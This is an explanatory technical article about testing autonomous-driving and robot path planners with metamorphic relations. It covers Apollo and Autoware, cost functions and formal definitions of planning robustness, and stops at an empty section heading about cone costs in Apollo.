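# Testing whether self-driving path planners keep the best path when the scene changes slightly

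## How self-driving software plans a path and how it is tested in simulation

A self-driving car's planner chooses the manoeuvre and the path, using what other parts of the driving software have perceived and predicted. Planners sometimes choose a good path through a scene, then abandon it after a change that should make no difference. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case from a simulator. A car left a junction by a clear lane. The researchers' tool then added two traffic cones near the junction exit, at the edges of that lane. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.1 metres, and a replay of the original drive among the cones confirmed that the car fitted. But when the software planned afresh, it classified the lane as impassable and took a worse path from the adjacent lane.

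The second drive still ends at the destination without a collision, so a test that checks only for crashes would pass it. To find this kind of fault, testers have to compare the two drives of the ego vehicle (the car driven by the software under test).

### The modules of a driving system

The software in that case was Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Its design is modular, with separate programs for separate steps. Localisation works out where the ego vehicle is, using satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). Perception finds other vehicles, obstacles and traffic lights in camera images, lidar scans and radar signals. Prediction forecasts where the moving objects will go, typically over the next several seconds, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). The planner uses all this to produce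 a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking commands.

Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, describe how these modules communicate in Apollo and in Autoware, another open-source system. Each module runs at its own pace, publishes its results on a shared message bus, and reads the latest results from the modules it depends on. At each planning cycle, the planner takes a snapshot of four messages: the start and destination, the ego vehicle's location, the state of the traffic lights, and the predicted trajectories of the obstacles. The snapshot contains no camera images, and a traffic cone appears in it as a list entry with a position and an outline.

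Unlike a path, a trajectory includes timing. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* defines a trajectory point as a path point with speed, acceleration and time attached. In Autoware, the trajectory usually reaches 10 seconds ahead, with a point every 0.1 seconds, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*. The planner issues a new trajectory every cycle, so the path a car has driven by the end of a test results from many trajectories, each of which replaced the one before.

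### Three layers of planning

Industrial planners commonly have three layers. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) calls them route planning, behavioural planning and local planning. Route planning picks the roads from a map, like a satnav. Behavioural planning makes driving decisions along the route, such as cruising, stopping, changing lanes or waiting at a junction. Local planning turns each decision into a precise line for the car to follow.

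The behavioural layer is largely responsible for choosing between lanes. In Autoware, for instance, the route can contain several parallel lanes without specifying which one to use. The behaviour modules supply a rough path, with points about a metre apart, and the area in which the car may drive. The motion modules, which do the local planning, then compute the final trajectory inside that area. If the area wrongly leaves out a usable lane, the motion modules cannot add it back.

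*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 "scenes" in version 7.0 of Apollo's planner, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. The planner selects a scene at every cycle. Each scene consists of stages, which for the right turn are stopping at the line, creeping into the junction and driving through it. Each stage runs a series of small tasks, including deciders, which determine what the car may do, and optimisers, which refine the resulting trajectory. Wan and colleagues found that one decider compares the free width of a lane with the width of the car and can mark the whole lane as blocked.

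A car that comes up behind a stationary vehicle might wait, change lanes, or pull out briefly and return, and Kim and colleagues point out that any of these can be reasonable. The standards for self-driving systems leave developers to decide which rule the car follows.

### Planners that learn

Some planners learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. In the narrow sense, an end-to-end system is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term is now used more broadly. Many current systems keep internal maps or representations of objects, but still count as end-to-end because their developers train the parts together to produce the final driving behaviour.

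A single network is meant to avoid problems caused by dividing the work between modules. A perception module may improve its detection score in ways that hardly matter for planning, and the planner works from a summary that discards part of what the sensors recorded. But engineers can debug or replace one part of a modular system at a time. A single network is difficult to debug and validate because it has no explicit list of lanes and obstacles for them to inspect, according to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*.

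Wan and colleagues described learned planners as experimental in 2022, but that has changed. The Autoware Foundation released Autoware 2.0 in November 2026 with a learned planner, the Diffusion Planner, as an option, though the rule-based planner remains the default. Much like a rule-based planner, the Diffusion Planner uses the map, the route, the tracked objects and the traffic lights to propose trajectories. Both kinds of planner produce a path, so testers can use the same method to compare driven paths for either kind. But a bad path is harder to trace to its cause when it comes from a learned planner, because there are no rules to read.

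### Running a test

Road tests alone cannot establish that a car drives acceptably. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer would need hundreds of millions of kilometres to show, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software can require new evidence. In simulation, testers can repeat rare and dangerous situations and run many of them at once. They can also repeat a drive with a single cone added and everything else in the script unchanged, which is hardly feasible in public traffic.

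These tests run in a closed loop. The simulator moves the other vehicles according to a script and passes the scene to the driving software. The software returns control commands, the simulator uses them to move the ego vehicle, and the cycle repeats. An early swerve therefore affects what the ego vehicle meets later.

The input to such a test is a scenario, which Cheng and colleagues write as *s* = {*A*, *P*}. *A* is the driving task (a start and a destination) and *P* is the set of participants. In their experiments, the participants are scripted vehicles, which follow preset waypoints, and static obstacles (traffic cones). *P* excludes the ego vehicle, which is the vehicle being tested. Running the scenario produces a trace, *O*(*s*) = {*o*₀, *o*₁, …, *oₖ*}. Each *o* records the position, heading, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and every participant at one instant. The sequence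 of the ego vehicle's positions is its driving path, *τ*(*s*).

Testers can take the trace from the simulator's own recorder or from the message bus. The bus also shows what each module sent, which helps them locate a fault. Because the modules run at their own pace, the planner may receive slightly different snapshots in two runs of the same scenario, and the drives can then differ. Testers have to allow for this variation when they compare two drives.

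Researchers use Apollo and Autoware largely because they can run, read and alter the code. Huai and colleagues also chose Apollo because it is the open version of a production-grade system, can run on real cars such as the Lincoln MKZ, and has a commercial version that Baidu uses for a robotaxi service in Wuhan, China. The system is built for level 4 automation, in which the car needs no human driver under certain conditions. Limited access to real hardware still holds back research on both platforms, according to *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026).

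Published tests can also use old versions of the software. Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0, and Baidu launched version 10.0 in December 2024 (Gabriella, *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development*, 2024). A fault in the older version may or may not be present in the newer one, or in the software of a commercial robotaxi.

### Perfect perception data

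In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the simulator bypasses the sensors and gives the driving software exact data about every object, known as perfect or ground-truth perception. Prediction, planning and control run as usual. According to Autoware's *Quick start demos*, Autoware's planning simulation similarly supplies ready-made perception and localisation results and tests only planning and control, while its "digital twin" demonstrations also simulate the cameras and lidar.

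Perfect perception data make it easier to locate a fault. If the ego vehicle gives up a lane because of a cone, the cause cannot be a camera error that placed the cone half a metre too far into the lane. The prediction module may still have supplied a wrong forecast, so the fault need not be in the planning code.

The test excludes every error made in turning the street scene into a list of objects, such as a missed cone, an outline that is too large, or a position that jitters from one moment to the next. Planners on real roads have to cope with such errors, so a safety margin that looks excessive with perfect data may have some use there.

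In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared detailed simulators with simple ones, which use exact object data and a simplified model of how the car moves. The simple simulators ran tests 1.8 to 4 times faster, but they can miss failures that depend on realistic sensing or physics, or produce failures that do not recur in the detailed simulators.

Even a detailed simulator differs from the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of that difference and found that only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A count of planner failures in simulation is good evidence that the tested software has those failures, but a poor guide to how often they would occur in traffic.

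### Test oracles and metamorphic relations

A test oracle is a way to decide whether the output of a run is right or wrong. Driving tests mostly use simple rules about events. Kim and colleagues' tool, for example, reported a failure when the ego vehicle collided, got stuck or did not complete its mission. A simulator can check such things automatically, but it has no equally simple check for whether the car took the best path through a new scene.

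Testers can sometimes check software without knowing the correct output by using a metamorphic relation, which must hold between the outputs of two or more related runs. For example, someone searching a shop's website for shoes under £100 doesn't know how many results to expect, but if narrowing the search to shoes under £80 returns more results, the search is faulty. For driving software, *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system that extracts metamorphic relations from traffic rules and uses them to turn a "source" test case into a "follow-up" one.

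For the car at the junction, the source test is the scene without cones and the follow-up is the scene with them. The relation requires the ego vehicle to take the same path in both. Ordinarily, a broken relation shows that something is wrong in at least one of the runs, but not which one. Cheng and colleagues reduce that doubt by starting from a seed scenario in which people have confirmed that the ego vehicle takes the best path, so the fault is more likely to be in the follow-up run.

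### Robustness, from pictures to paths

Researchers who study neural networks call a model robust if its correct answers survive small disturbances of the input. The standard example is a program that labels photographs, which should still label a picture of a cat "cat" after someone adds faint noise to it. A classifier *f* is robust at a correctly labelled picture *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x*′ within a small distance of *x*. The tester can set that distance as a number, such as the largest permitted change to any pixel. The right label is known in advance, and checking whether two labels match takes no judgement.

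Cheng and colleagues apply this definition to planners. A planner is robust at a seed scenario *s* if its path *τ*(*s*′) is equivalent to *τ*(*s*) in every scenario *s*′ produced from *s* by a path-preserving change. Such a change leaves the original best path the best one. The definition has the same form as the one for pictures, but the tester must decide much more before using it.

One difficulty is limiting how much the scene changes, because counting pixels doesn't measure how different two traffic scenes are. Moving a cone by half a metre may matter in the middle of a lane but not beside the kerb, and a vehicle that starts far away can drive into the ego vehicle's path ten seconds later. The added objects must also move in physically possible ways.

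The right answer is also harder to know for a path planner than for an image classifier. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after faint noise is added, but adding another vehicle to a scene may make a different path the best one, in which case the planner is right to switch. Cheng and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to guarantee that a change leaves the best path the same, so they use changes that are unlikely to alter it.

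The tester then has to compare the two results. Labels can be checked for an exact match, but two drives down the same lane almost never coincide to the centimetre, and human drivers also weave a little. Someone therefore has to decide how far the second drive may stray from the first before it counts as a different path.

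## What makes a path optimal, and why a test cannot simply look it up

Comparing two drives only makes sense if the tester knows that one path through the seed scenario is the best. "Best" can mean the path with the lowest cost under the planner's own formula, the path that scores best on an outside measure such as travel time, or the path that competent human drivers would choose. In simple scenes, these are usually the same path. When they differ, a drive can be optimal by one definition and poor by another, so the tester has to state which definition the test uses.

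### The planner's own cost function

Some planners give every candidate path a number, called its cost, and choose the path with the lowest. Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) studied a planner of this type from an industrial partner in *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner*. At each timestep, the planner lists possible short paths from the front of the car to a grid of points ahead. It calculates each path's cost from its safety, comfort, compliance with road rules and the physical limits of the car. The car then follows the lowest-cost path for the next few seconds.

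The designers control the scoring through six weights. For a short path *p*, the weighted cost is

*c*(*p*) = *w*₁*a*(*p*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*p*) + *w*₃*x*₃(*p*) + *w*₄*x*₄(*p*) + *w*₅*x*₅(*p*) + *w*₆*x*₆(*p*)

Here *a*(*p*) is the highest sideways acceleration along the path. Each *x* is 1 if the path exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise. The limits apply to sideways acceleration (*x*₂), speed (*x*₃), forward acceleration (*x*₄), braking (*x*₅) and curvature (*x*₆). The weight *w*₁ therefore sets a penalty that grows steadily with *a*(*p*), while the other five weights are fixed penalties for exceeding a limit.

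Suppose a car comes up behind a parked van. Path A goes round the van, with a peak sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². Path B stays in the lane and brakes hard, so its sideways acceleration is only 0.5 m/s², but it exceeds the braking limit. Neither path exceeds any other limit. With *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₅ = 5, path A costs 2 × 2 = 4 and path B costs 2 × 0.5 + 5 = 6, so the car goes round the van. If the street stays the same but the designers raise *w*₁ to 4, path A costs 8 and path B costs 7, so the car brakes instead.

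Raising the speeding penalty, *w*₃, would not change the choice here because neither path breaks the speed limit. As Laurent and colleagues point out, a new weight can change the choice only if it changes the candidates' costs by different amounts.

They measured how much the weights mattered by multiplying each one in turn by seven factors between 0 and 10. This gave 42 altered planners, which they ran through ten scenarios alongside the original. When the car drove straight on while another car passed in the opposite direction, all 42 took the original path. When the car had to overtake a parked car before an oncoming one arrived, altering any of four weights could change the path. For two of the weights, a change of 10% was enough in at least one scenario. But the comparison counted any difference in position, so some of the new paths may have been almost identical to the originals.

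The planner's own cost is a weak standard for a test. A planner that always picks the lowest-cost candidate is optimal by this standard, however badly its designers chose the weights. The standard also covers only the candidates the planner considered. If an earlier step wrongly rules out a lane, the planner never scores a path through it. And because the planner scores only a few seconds at a time, a series of lowest-cost short paths may not make up the lowest-cost drive.

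### Outside measures and human judgement

An outside measure scores the finished drive without using the planner's internal workings, so it also suits learned planners that have no explicit cost function. Laurent and colleagues measured safety by the smallest distance between the car and any other object, and comfort by the largest acceleration during the drive. Travel time, path length and energy use are other possible measures.

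Any single measure leaves out much of what makes a drive good. A car that waits behind a parked van for five minutes scores well on distance and acceleration. Scoring by travel time would penalize that wait, but it would also reward speeding. A tester can add several measures together, but must choose how to weight them, and different weights could reverse the ranking of two paths.

Two different paths can also get the same score. In one of Laurent and colleagues' scenarios, two objects crossed the street close in front of the car. Without its speeding penalty, the planner took a different path, but the car's smallest distance from the objects stayed the same.

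People can weigh time, comfort and caution without a formula, and they know how drivers ordinarily behave. Cheng and colleagues, one of whom had industrial expertise, relied on this judgment when they all checked that the ego vehicle took the optimal path in their seed scenarios. They also reviewed the changed scenarios in which their tool reported a non-optimal path. Across six seed scenarios, the tool flagged 63.9 of these on average, but the reviewers unanimously judged the new path worse in only 38.7. One reason for the gap is that a different route can look just as good to a human. The reviewers were also few and had built the tool themselves, so another group of drivers might have judged the paths differently.

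In tests of planners, the optimal path is the one with the lowest cost among those that complete the task safely. A stated formula or a stated human judgement determines the cost.

### Why testers cannot compute the answer

A test oracle for driving could be a slower, more thorough program that works out the optimal path, which the tester then compares with the path the car took. This approach has several problems.

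The best path depends on what other drivers do, including how they react to the ego vehicle. If the other vehicles follow a fixed script, the program can read the script and find a path through a gap that no driver could have foreseen. The planner under test has only its predictions, so it would fail such a test without making a mistake. If the other vehicles react, the program needs a model of their behaviour, and the path it finds is optimal only if drivers behave as the model predicts.

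The program also needs a cost function, a safety margin and a model of how the car moves. If the tester copies these from the planner under test, the program and the planner are likely to make the same errors, such as leaving too much room beside a cone. If the tester chooses different ones, the two paths may differ only because the cost functions use different weights.

There may also be several good paths. Liu, Luu and colleagues note in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* that two points can have more than one shortest path between them, even on a plain road map. In traffic, passing an obstacle on the left may cost almost the same as passing it on the right. An oracle that accepts only the lowest-cost path would then fail a car for a difference too small for a passenger to notice.

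Finally, finding the optimal path takes a lot of computation. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) state in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* that deciding whether a program's plan is non-optimal is as hard as finding an optimal plan. A tester who had to do this for every scene could run far fewer tests. *Mutation Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (2024) says that because of this difficulty, researchers have studied whether planners produce valid plans and whether they find a plan when one exists, but have largely left optimality unchecked.

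Even a crash does not prove that the planner chose badly. Laurent and colleagues observe that a car can make the best possible decision and still be unable to avoid a crash.

### Substitutes for the missing answer

Testers have several ways to judge a path without knowing the optimal one. The most direct is to have people confirm it. This works for a few seed scenarios, but people can't review every scene that a tool generates, and testers can't use a panel's judgment of one scene to decide the next.

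Rules drawn from driving norms need no reviewer once written. Wan and colleagues use rules they call planning invariants to find cars that stop or give up a manoeuvre without good reason. Another rule from earlier research is that a car should slow down by 25% in rain. Such rules work well for obvious errors, but each covers only the situations its author had in mind, and few would determine which of two open lanes is better.

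A reference planner is a second planner whose path the tester compares with the first planner's path. It doesn't have to find the optimal path, because any better path that also completes the task safely proves that the original was not optimal. Eisenhut and colleagues describe tools that search for improvements to a finished plan, but if the search finds none, the plan may still be poor. For a car, the better path would also have to be one that the planner could have chosen with the information it had at the time.

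The remaining substitute is a metamorphic relation, which compares two or more runs of the same planner. In Eisenhut and colleagues' experiments, using metamorphic relations revealed faults much faster than searching for a better plan, and combining the two almost always worked best. The planners they tested solved standard planning puzzles, so the result may not apply to driving.

### Equalities and inequalities

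Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, write a metamorphic relation as

∀*x*, ∀*y*: *r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) ⟹ *r*ₒ(*P*(*x*), *P*(*y*))

*P* is the program under test, and *x* and *y* are two inputs. When the inputs satisfy the relation *r*ᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation *r*ₒ. For a path planner, *r*ₒ can be an equality, which requires the same path in both runs, as in the test with the cones at the junction. It can also be an inequality, which requires only that the path for a harder task does not score better than the path for an easier one.

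Liu and colleagues illustrate an inequality with a program that finds the shortest distance between two points in a network. Let *g*(*A*, *B*) be the true shortest distance from *A* to *B*. For any third point *C*,

*g*(*A*, *C*) + *g*(*C*, *B*) ≥ *g*(*A*, *B*)

A route from *A* to *B* via *C* can't be shorter than the shortest route from *A* to *B*. Suppose a tester runs the program for three trips, and it returns 12 km from *A* to *B*, 5 km from *A* to *C* and 4 km from *C* to *B*. The trip via *C* adds up to 9 km, which is less than 12, so the tester can tell that the program is faulty without knowing any of the true distances.

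The broken relation does not show which of the three numbers is wrong, but an actual drive is easier to interpret. If a car travels from *A* to *B* via *C* in 9 km, a 9 km route exists, so the car's 12 km drive from *A* to *B* was not the shortest.

A faulty program can still satisfy the relation. If it doubles every distance, both sides of the inequality double and the test passes. Gross and colleagues therefore describe metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. They add that many relations reveal few faults because they concern trivial properties or are too permissive.

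Equalities and inequalities miss different faults. An equality misses a fault if the planner takes the same bad path both times, and it gives a false alarm if the change to the scene has made another path better. An inequality allows the best path to change, but it detects a fault only when the planner's path scores better on the harder task than on the easier one. It would have missed the fault at the junction, because adding cones cannot make the junction easier to leave, and the drive with the cones was indeed the worse of the two. Cheng and colleagues found the fault because they required the path to stay the same.

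### Robots that take a shorter route when given more to do

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied inequalities to simulated household robots. Its method, NoD-DGMT, looks for tasks that a robot completes but could have completed at a lower cost. Let Θ be the set of all action sequences that complete the task, and let *C*(*θ*) be the cost of a sequence *θ*. A sequence *θ* in Θ is non-optimal if Θ contains some *θ*′ with *C*(*θ*′) < *C*(*θ*). In the experiments, the cost was the number of steps.

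The robot receives an instruction such as "go to a pillow". It views the rooms through a camera and chooses one action at a time, such as moving ahead or turning left. NoD-DGMT runs the original task, changes it in one of four ways, and runs it again:

- Position: the robot first heads for a different object, for a quarter of the number of steps in the original run, and then continues to its real goal.
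- Action: halfway through the original sequence, the tester replaces the planned action with a very different one, and the robot plans afresh from there.
- Condition: the tester narrows the robot's field of view, to as little as 75% of the original.
- Scene: the tester changes the lighting and the materials of objects in the rooms.

None of these changes should produce a shorter run. With the position and action changes, the robot still ends at the original target, so the second run also completes the original task. If it takes fewer steps, the first run can't have been the shortest. A route that brings an object into a narrow field of view should also bring it into a wide one, and the same steps still work when the furniture changes colour.

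In one test, a robot looking for a toilet wandered through several rooms and took 367 steps. When the testers added an intermediate goal, it finished in 113 steps, 69% fewer.

Wu and colleagues tested four learned planners in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms. For each relation, they used 200 original tests and 200 changed ones. DINOv2 and SigLIP are named after the systems that process their camera images. SigLIP-Nav uses the same image system as SigLIP but trained on a separate navigation dataset, and SigLIP-Det receives exact object detections from the simulator. The table shows how often each planner violated each relation.

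| Planner | Position | Action | Condition | Scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 23.7% | 15.7% | 32.6% | 34.0% | 26.5% |
| SigLIP | 27.0% | 20.0% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 31.2% |
| SigLIP-Nav | 33.3% | 21.0% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| SigLIP-Det | 50.3% | 24.5% | 36.9% | 36.3% | 37.0% |

The overall average was 31.9%. In many violations, the second run was more than 20% shorter than the first, although violations of the action relation were mostly smaller. NoD-DGMT picks the candidate that differs most from the original, such as the intermediate goal furthest from the original route. Without this selection, the average fell to about 27.6%.

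They also tried a rule that needs only one run: an optimal robot should not enter the same square of floor more than twice. This rule flagged 5.1% of tests. It misses many poor routes that a second run reveals, because a robot can take a very long way round without entering any square more than twice.

A lower violation rate does not necessarily mean a better planner. SigLIP's image system performs better than DINOv2's on the standard test set for these tasks, yet DINOv2 had the lowest violation rate. A planner commits a violation only when it does better on the changed task than on the original, so a planner that takes equally long routes on both will pass. NoD-DGMT also skips the comparison if the robot fails either task.

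A more serious difficulty is that the robots start without the target's location, and a detour may bring it into view by luck. In one test, a robot took 149 steps to reach a bed in bright light but 44 in dim light. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the bed standing out better against a darker background. The 149-step run was non-optimal by their definition because a shorter route existed, but the robot could not have identified that route at the start. Some violations therefore show inefficient searching or bad luck rather than a poor choice among known routes. Missing information is a weaker explanation for violations by a driving planner that receives exact data on every object, though what other drivers will do is still unknown.

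The scene relation also catches only half of the cases it could. It reports a fault if new lighting makes the run shorter, but not if it makes the run longer. Since either version of the room can serve as the original, a tester could swap them and count those cases too.

Step count is also a narrow measure. A route with fewer steps may use more energy, and a hospital robot may need to put safety before speed.

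### Easier versions of the same task

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar inequality to decide whether a crash was avoidable. The paper tests action policies, in this case neural networks that choose the next action from the current state of a game. A crash alone doesn't prove that a policy chose badly, since some situations make a crash unavoidable. In a game about landing a spacecraft, at least half of the failures checked were unavoidable.

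Their solution is to compare how the policy does from two starting states, one easier than the other. They say a state *t* relaxes a state *s* if, whenever some policy succeeds from *s*, some policy would also succeed from *t* under the same random events. If the policy under test succeeds from the harder state *s* but fails from the easier state *t*, the failure from *t* was avoidable, so the policy is at fault.

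One of their games is a simplified driving task. A car must reach the end of a two-lane road, with fast traffic on the left and slow traffic on the right, without a collision. The tester makes a state easier by removing a car ahead. The other cars keep to their lanes and speeds, so every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe. If the policy gets through with the extra car but crashes without it, it could have avoided the crash by driving as it did the first time. This guarantee depends on the other cars not reacting. If they did, removing one car might let another speed up and create a new danger.

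The driving game was small enough for Eniser and colleagues to compute the correct answers, so they could check how many faults the method missed. When they fixed the random events in advance, the method found an average of 71.2 of 79.8 faults. When they compared the probability of failure over many random events, it found 553.2 of 588.7.

They also tried an equality rule, "don't change decision", which requires a policy that succeeds from the harder state to choose the same action from the easier one. This found only 40.3 of the 79.8 faults. The rule compares a single action, so it misses policies that start with the same action in both states and go wrong later. It also produces false alarms, which the 40.3 excludes, because a different action may work just as well. Cheng and colleagues' test avoids the first problem by comparing whole drives, but it still has to allow for other paths that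 are equally good.

The size of the change matters for relaxations. If the easier state is much easier, even a poor policy will probably succeed from it. If the harder state is much harder, the policy will probably fail from both, and the comparison gives no result. Eniser and colleagues therefore made one small change at a time. Their method looks only for failures, so a policy passes if it reaches the end of the road safely, even if it is slow.

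Eisenhut and colleagues extend the idea to costs by estimating how much easier one state is than another. Let *h*\*(*s*) be the cost of the best possible plan from state *s*, and let *c*(*s*) be the cost of the plan that the policy actually follows. They compute a number *D*(*s*, *t*) that satisfies

*D*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *h*\*(*s*) − *h*\*(*t*)

If *c*(*s*) − *c*(*t*) < *D*(*s*, *t*), the policy's plan from *t* is not optimal. For example, suppose *D*(*s*, *t*) = −2, so the best plan from *t* costs at most 2 more than the best plan from *s*. The policy's plan costs 10 from *s* and 15 from *t*. The best plan from *s* costs at most 10, so the best plan from *t* costs at most 12, and the policy's plan from *t* costs at least 3 more than that best plan.

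This version can detect a fault even when the harder task has a higher cost, which an ordinary inequality allows. It could in principle catch the car at the junction. If two cones at the edges of a lane can add at most a second to the best drive, and the car takes ten seconds longer, the drive with the cones is not optimal. A reliable limit on the extra cost is hard to find. Eisenhut and colleagues calculate it automatically, but they need a formal description of every action and its effects, which traffic simulators do not normally include.

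### Teams of robots and drones

Multi-agent path finding is the problem of planning routes for many robots at once, for example in a warehouse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue in *MET-MAPF* that a test must do more than check whether every robot arrives without a collision, because a robot might still follow an unnecessarily long path. Their ten metamorphic relations cover the surroundings, the behaviour of single robots and the interactions between robots. These relations found violations that a check on arrivals missed, and different relations exposed different kinds of violation, so a tester who used only one would overlook some faults. *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi Agent Path Finding Algorithms* (2026) applies relations both to the quality of the plans and to whether the software finds a plan whenever one exists.

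In *Application of metamorphic testing on UAV path planning software*, Wu, Xi and colleagues (2023) proved three relations for drone planners that search a grid. They tested the official release of a planner and a version with faults they had inserted. The relations revealed the inserted faults, and combinations of relations detected more than single relations did.

Proving the relation for grid search removes one source of false alarms, since a correct grid search can never break it. But the proof applies only to that type of planner. A grid search has a clearly defined problem and cost, and software that plans for a team of robots controls everything that moves. A self-driving car shares the road with vehicles it doesn't control, so a relation that holds exactly on a grid may have exceptions in traffic.

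Relations that allow small differences between runs also need a threshold. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), which tested robots that follow spoken or written commands, found that relations complement checks on whether the robot achieved its goal. The relations showed how the robot carried out the task, but people had to tune the thresholds by hand.

### The formal definition of planning robustness

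In symbols, the definition of planning robustness by Cheng and colleagues is an equality:

∀*s*′: ‖*s* − *s*′‖δ = True ⟹ *ε*(*τ*(*s*), *τ*(*s*′)) = True

The symbol *s* stands for the seed scenario and *s*′ for a changed one, and ∀*s*′ means "for every changed scenario".

The expression ‖*s* − *s*′‖δ is a yes-or-no condition, although it is written like a distance. It is true if *s*′ results from *s* by a path-preserving change, *δ*. Such a change alters only the other vehicles and obstacles, so the ego vehicle keeps the same start and destination.

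The arrow ⟹ means "implies". The consistency check *ε*, to the right of the arrow, compares the ego vehicle's paths in the two scenarios, *τ*(*s*) and *τ*(*s*′), and is true if they are similar enough to count as the same.

The definition has no cost function, so it relies entirely on the reviewers' judgement that the seed's path is optimal and on the claim that the change preserves the best path. If the reviewers approved a poor path, a planner would count as robust for keeping it but not for switching to a better one. The definition also treats *τ*(*s*) as a single path, although repeated runs of the same scenario can produce different paths.

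A planner that takes a different path and then crashes violates the definition, but Cheng and colleagues set such cases aside because ordinary collision tests can find them. They look for non-optimal decision scenarios, in which the ego vehicle finishes safely but leaves the path that was still best.

The definition covers every changed scenario, so a single counterexample shows that a planner does not meet it. The counterexample must satisfy the condition on the left of the arrow, however. If the added cones block the lane, the result is not evidence about robustness. Testing cannot prove that a planner meets the definition, because objects can stand anywhere within a continuous area and other vehicles can move at any speed in a continuous range, which makes infinitely many scenarios. A planner that keeps its lane with a cone in one position might still leave it when the cone is ten centimetres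 further along.

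## Changes to a scene that leave the best path unchanged

Switching paths after a scene changes is a mistake only if the planner's old path is still the best one. A tool that changes scenes automatically must therefore keep the best path the same, even though it has no information about path costs. The condition for such a change follows from a short argument about those costs.

### When a change is harmless

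Let *J*(*π*) be the cost of a path *π* in the seed scenario and *J*′(*π*) its cost in the changed one. Let *π*\* be the best path in the seed. Suppose that no path becomes cheaper and that *π*\* costs the same as before. Then, for every path *π*,

*J*′(*π*) ≥ *J*(*π*) ≥ *J*(*π*\*) = *J*′(*π*\*)

The first step holds because no path's cost decreased, the second because *π*\* was the best path in the seed, and the third because the cost of *π*\* did not change. So the cost of *π*\* is still no higher than that of any other path. If the change completely blocks another path, its cost becomes infinite and the argument still holds.

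Suppose a car can leave a junction by a clear lane at a cost of 10.0 or by the adjacent lane at a cost of 11.5. If a delivery van stops in the adjacent lane and raises its cost to 14.0, the clear lane is still best, so a planner that abandons it has made a mistake.

Mathematicians use the same reasoning to study how far costs can change before an optimal solution stops being optimal. *Extending the definition of single and set tolerances* (Jäger and Turkensteen, 2024) covers problems in which a solution is a set of elements, each with its own cost. An optimal solution stays optimal however much the cost of an element outside it rises. *Algorithms for Computing Set Tolerances* (Jäger and Panasenko, 2026) covers the case where the costs are added together, which includes finding the shortest path through a network. Neither paper deals with traffic, where the cost of a stretch of road depends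 on when the car arrives and who else is there. For driving, the argument is informal, and a tester has to check in each case that both conditions hold.

### How the argument fails

Removing an obstacle can lower the cost of another path enough to make it the best one. Suppose the best path costs 10.0 and the adjacent lane costs 11.5, partly because the car has to steer round a parked lorry. Without the lorry, the adjacent lane costs 9.5, and the planner is right to switch. Jäger and Turkensteen also give a limit on how far an element's cost can fall before the best solution changes. The limit is the cost of the best solution that uses that element, minus the cost of the best solution overall. Here it is 11.5 − 10.0 = 1.5, and removing the lorry lowers the cost by 2.0. Deleting a road user is therefore harmless only if that road user doesn't affect any path worth considering.

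An inequality is a better check when the change removes obstacles. Wu and colleagues point out that removing obstacles from a robot's path should not increase the number of steps in its plan.

Adding a vehicle can also make another path better if other drivers react to it. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a slow bus because a stream of cars in the next lane leaves no gap. The tester adds a car that pulls out in front of the stream, and the drivers behind it brake. This opens a gap that makes overtaking the bus the better choice, even though the new car never came near the ego vehicle's old path.

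The new object can also raise the cost of the old best path without blocking it. If the other paths' costs stay the same, the old path remains the best as long as the increase is smaller than the gap between its cost and the next-lowest cost. In the junction example, that gap is 11.5 − 10.0 = 1.5. If a cone beside the clear lane makes the car slow down a little and adds 0.4, the lane's cost rises to 10.4 and it is still the best. If the cone stands further in and adds 2.0, the cost rises to 12.0 and the adjacent lane becomes the best, even though the car could still drive through the clear lane.

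In Jäger and Panasenko's formula, when the cost of one element of the best solution rises, the margin is the cost of the best solution that avoids this element, minus the cost of the original best solution. Suppose a third path costs 10.3 and passes the same cone as the best path before moving into another lane. The cone raises the cost of both paths by the same amount, so the third path cannot replace the best one, and the margin is still 1.5, not 0.3.

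Several small additions can together use up the margin. If two cones add 0.8 each, the clear lane would still be the best path with either cone alone, but both would raise its total to 11.6 and it would no longer be the best. This matters for a tool that keeps adding objects to scenes it has already changed.

A tester who relies on human judgement cannot measure how much better the best path is than the next best, but can choose seed scenarios where the difference is obviously large. For example, if the only alternative to a clear lane needs four lane changes, adding a cone at the edge is unlikely to make that alternative the best path. If the road has two equally good lanes, almost any change could affect which path is best.

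### What a cone costs in Apollo

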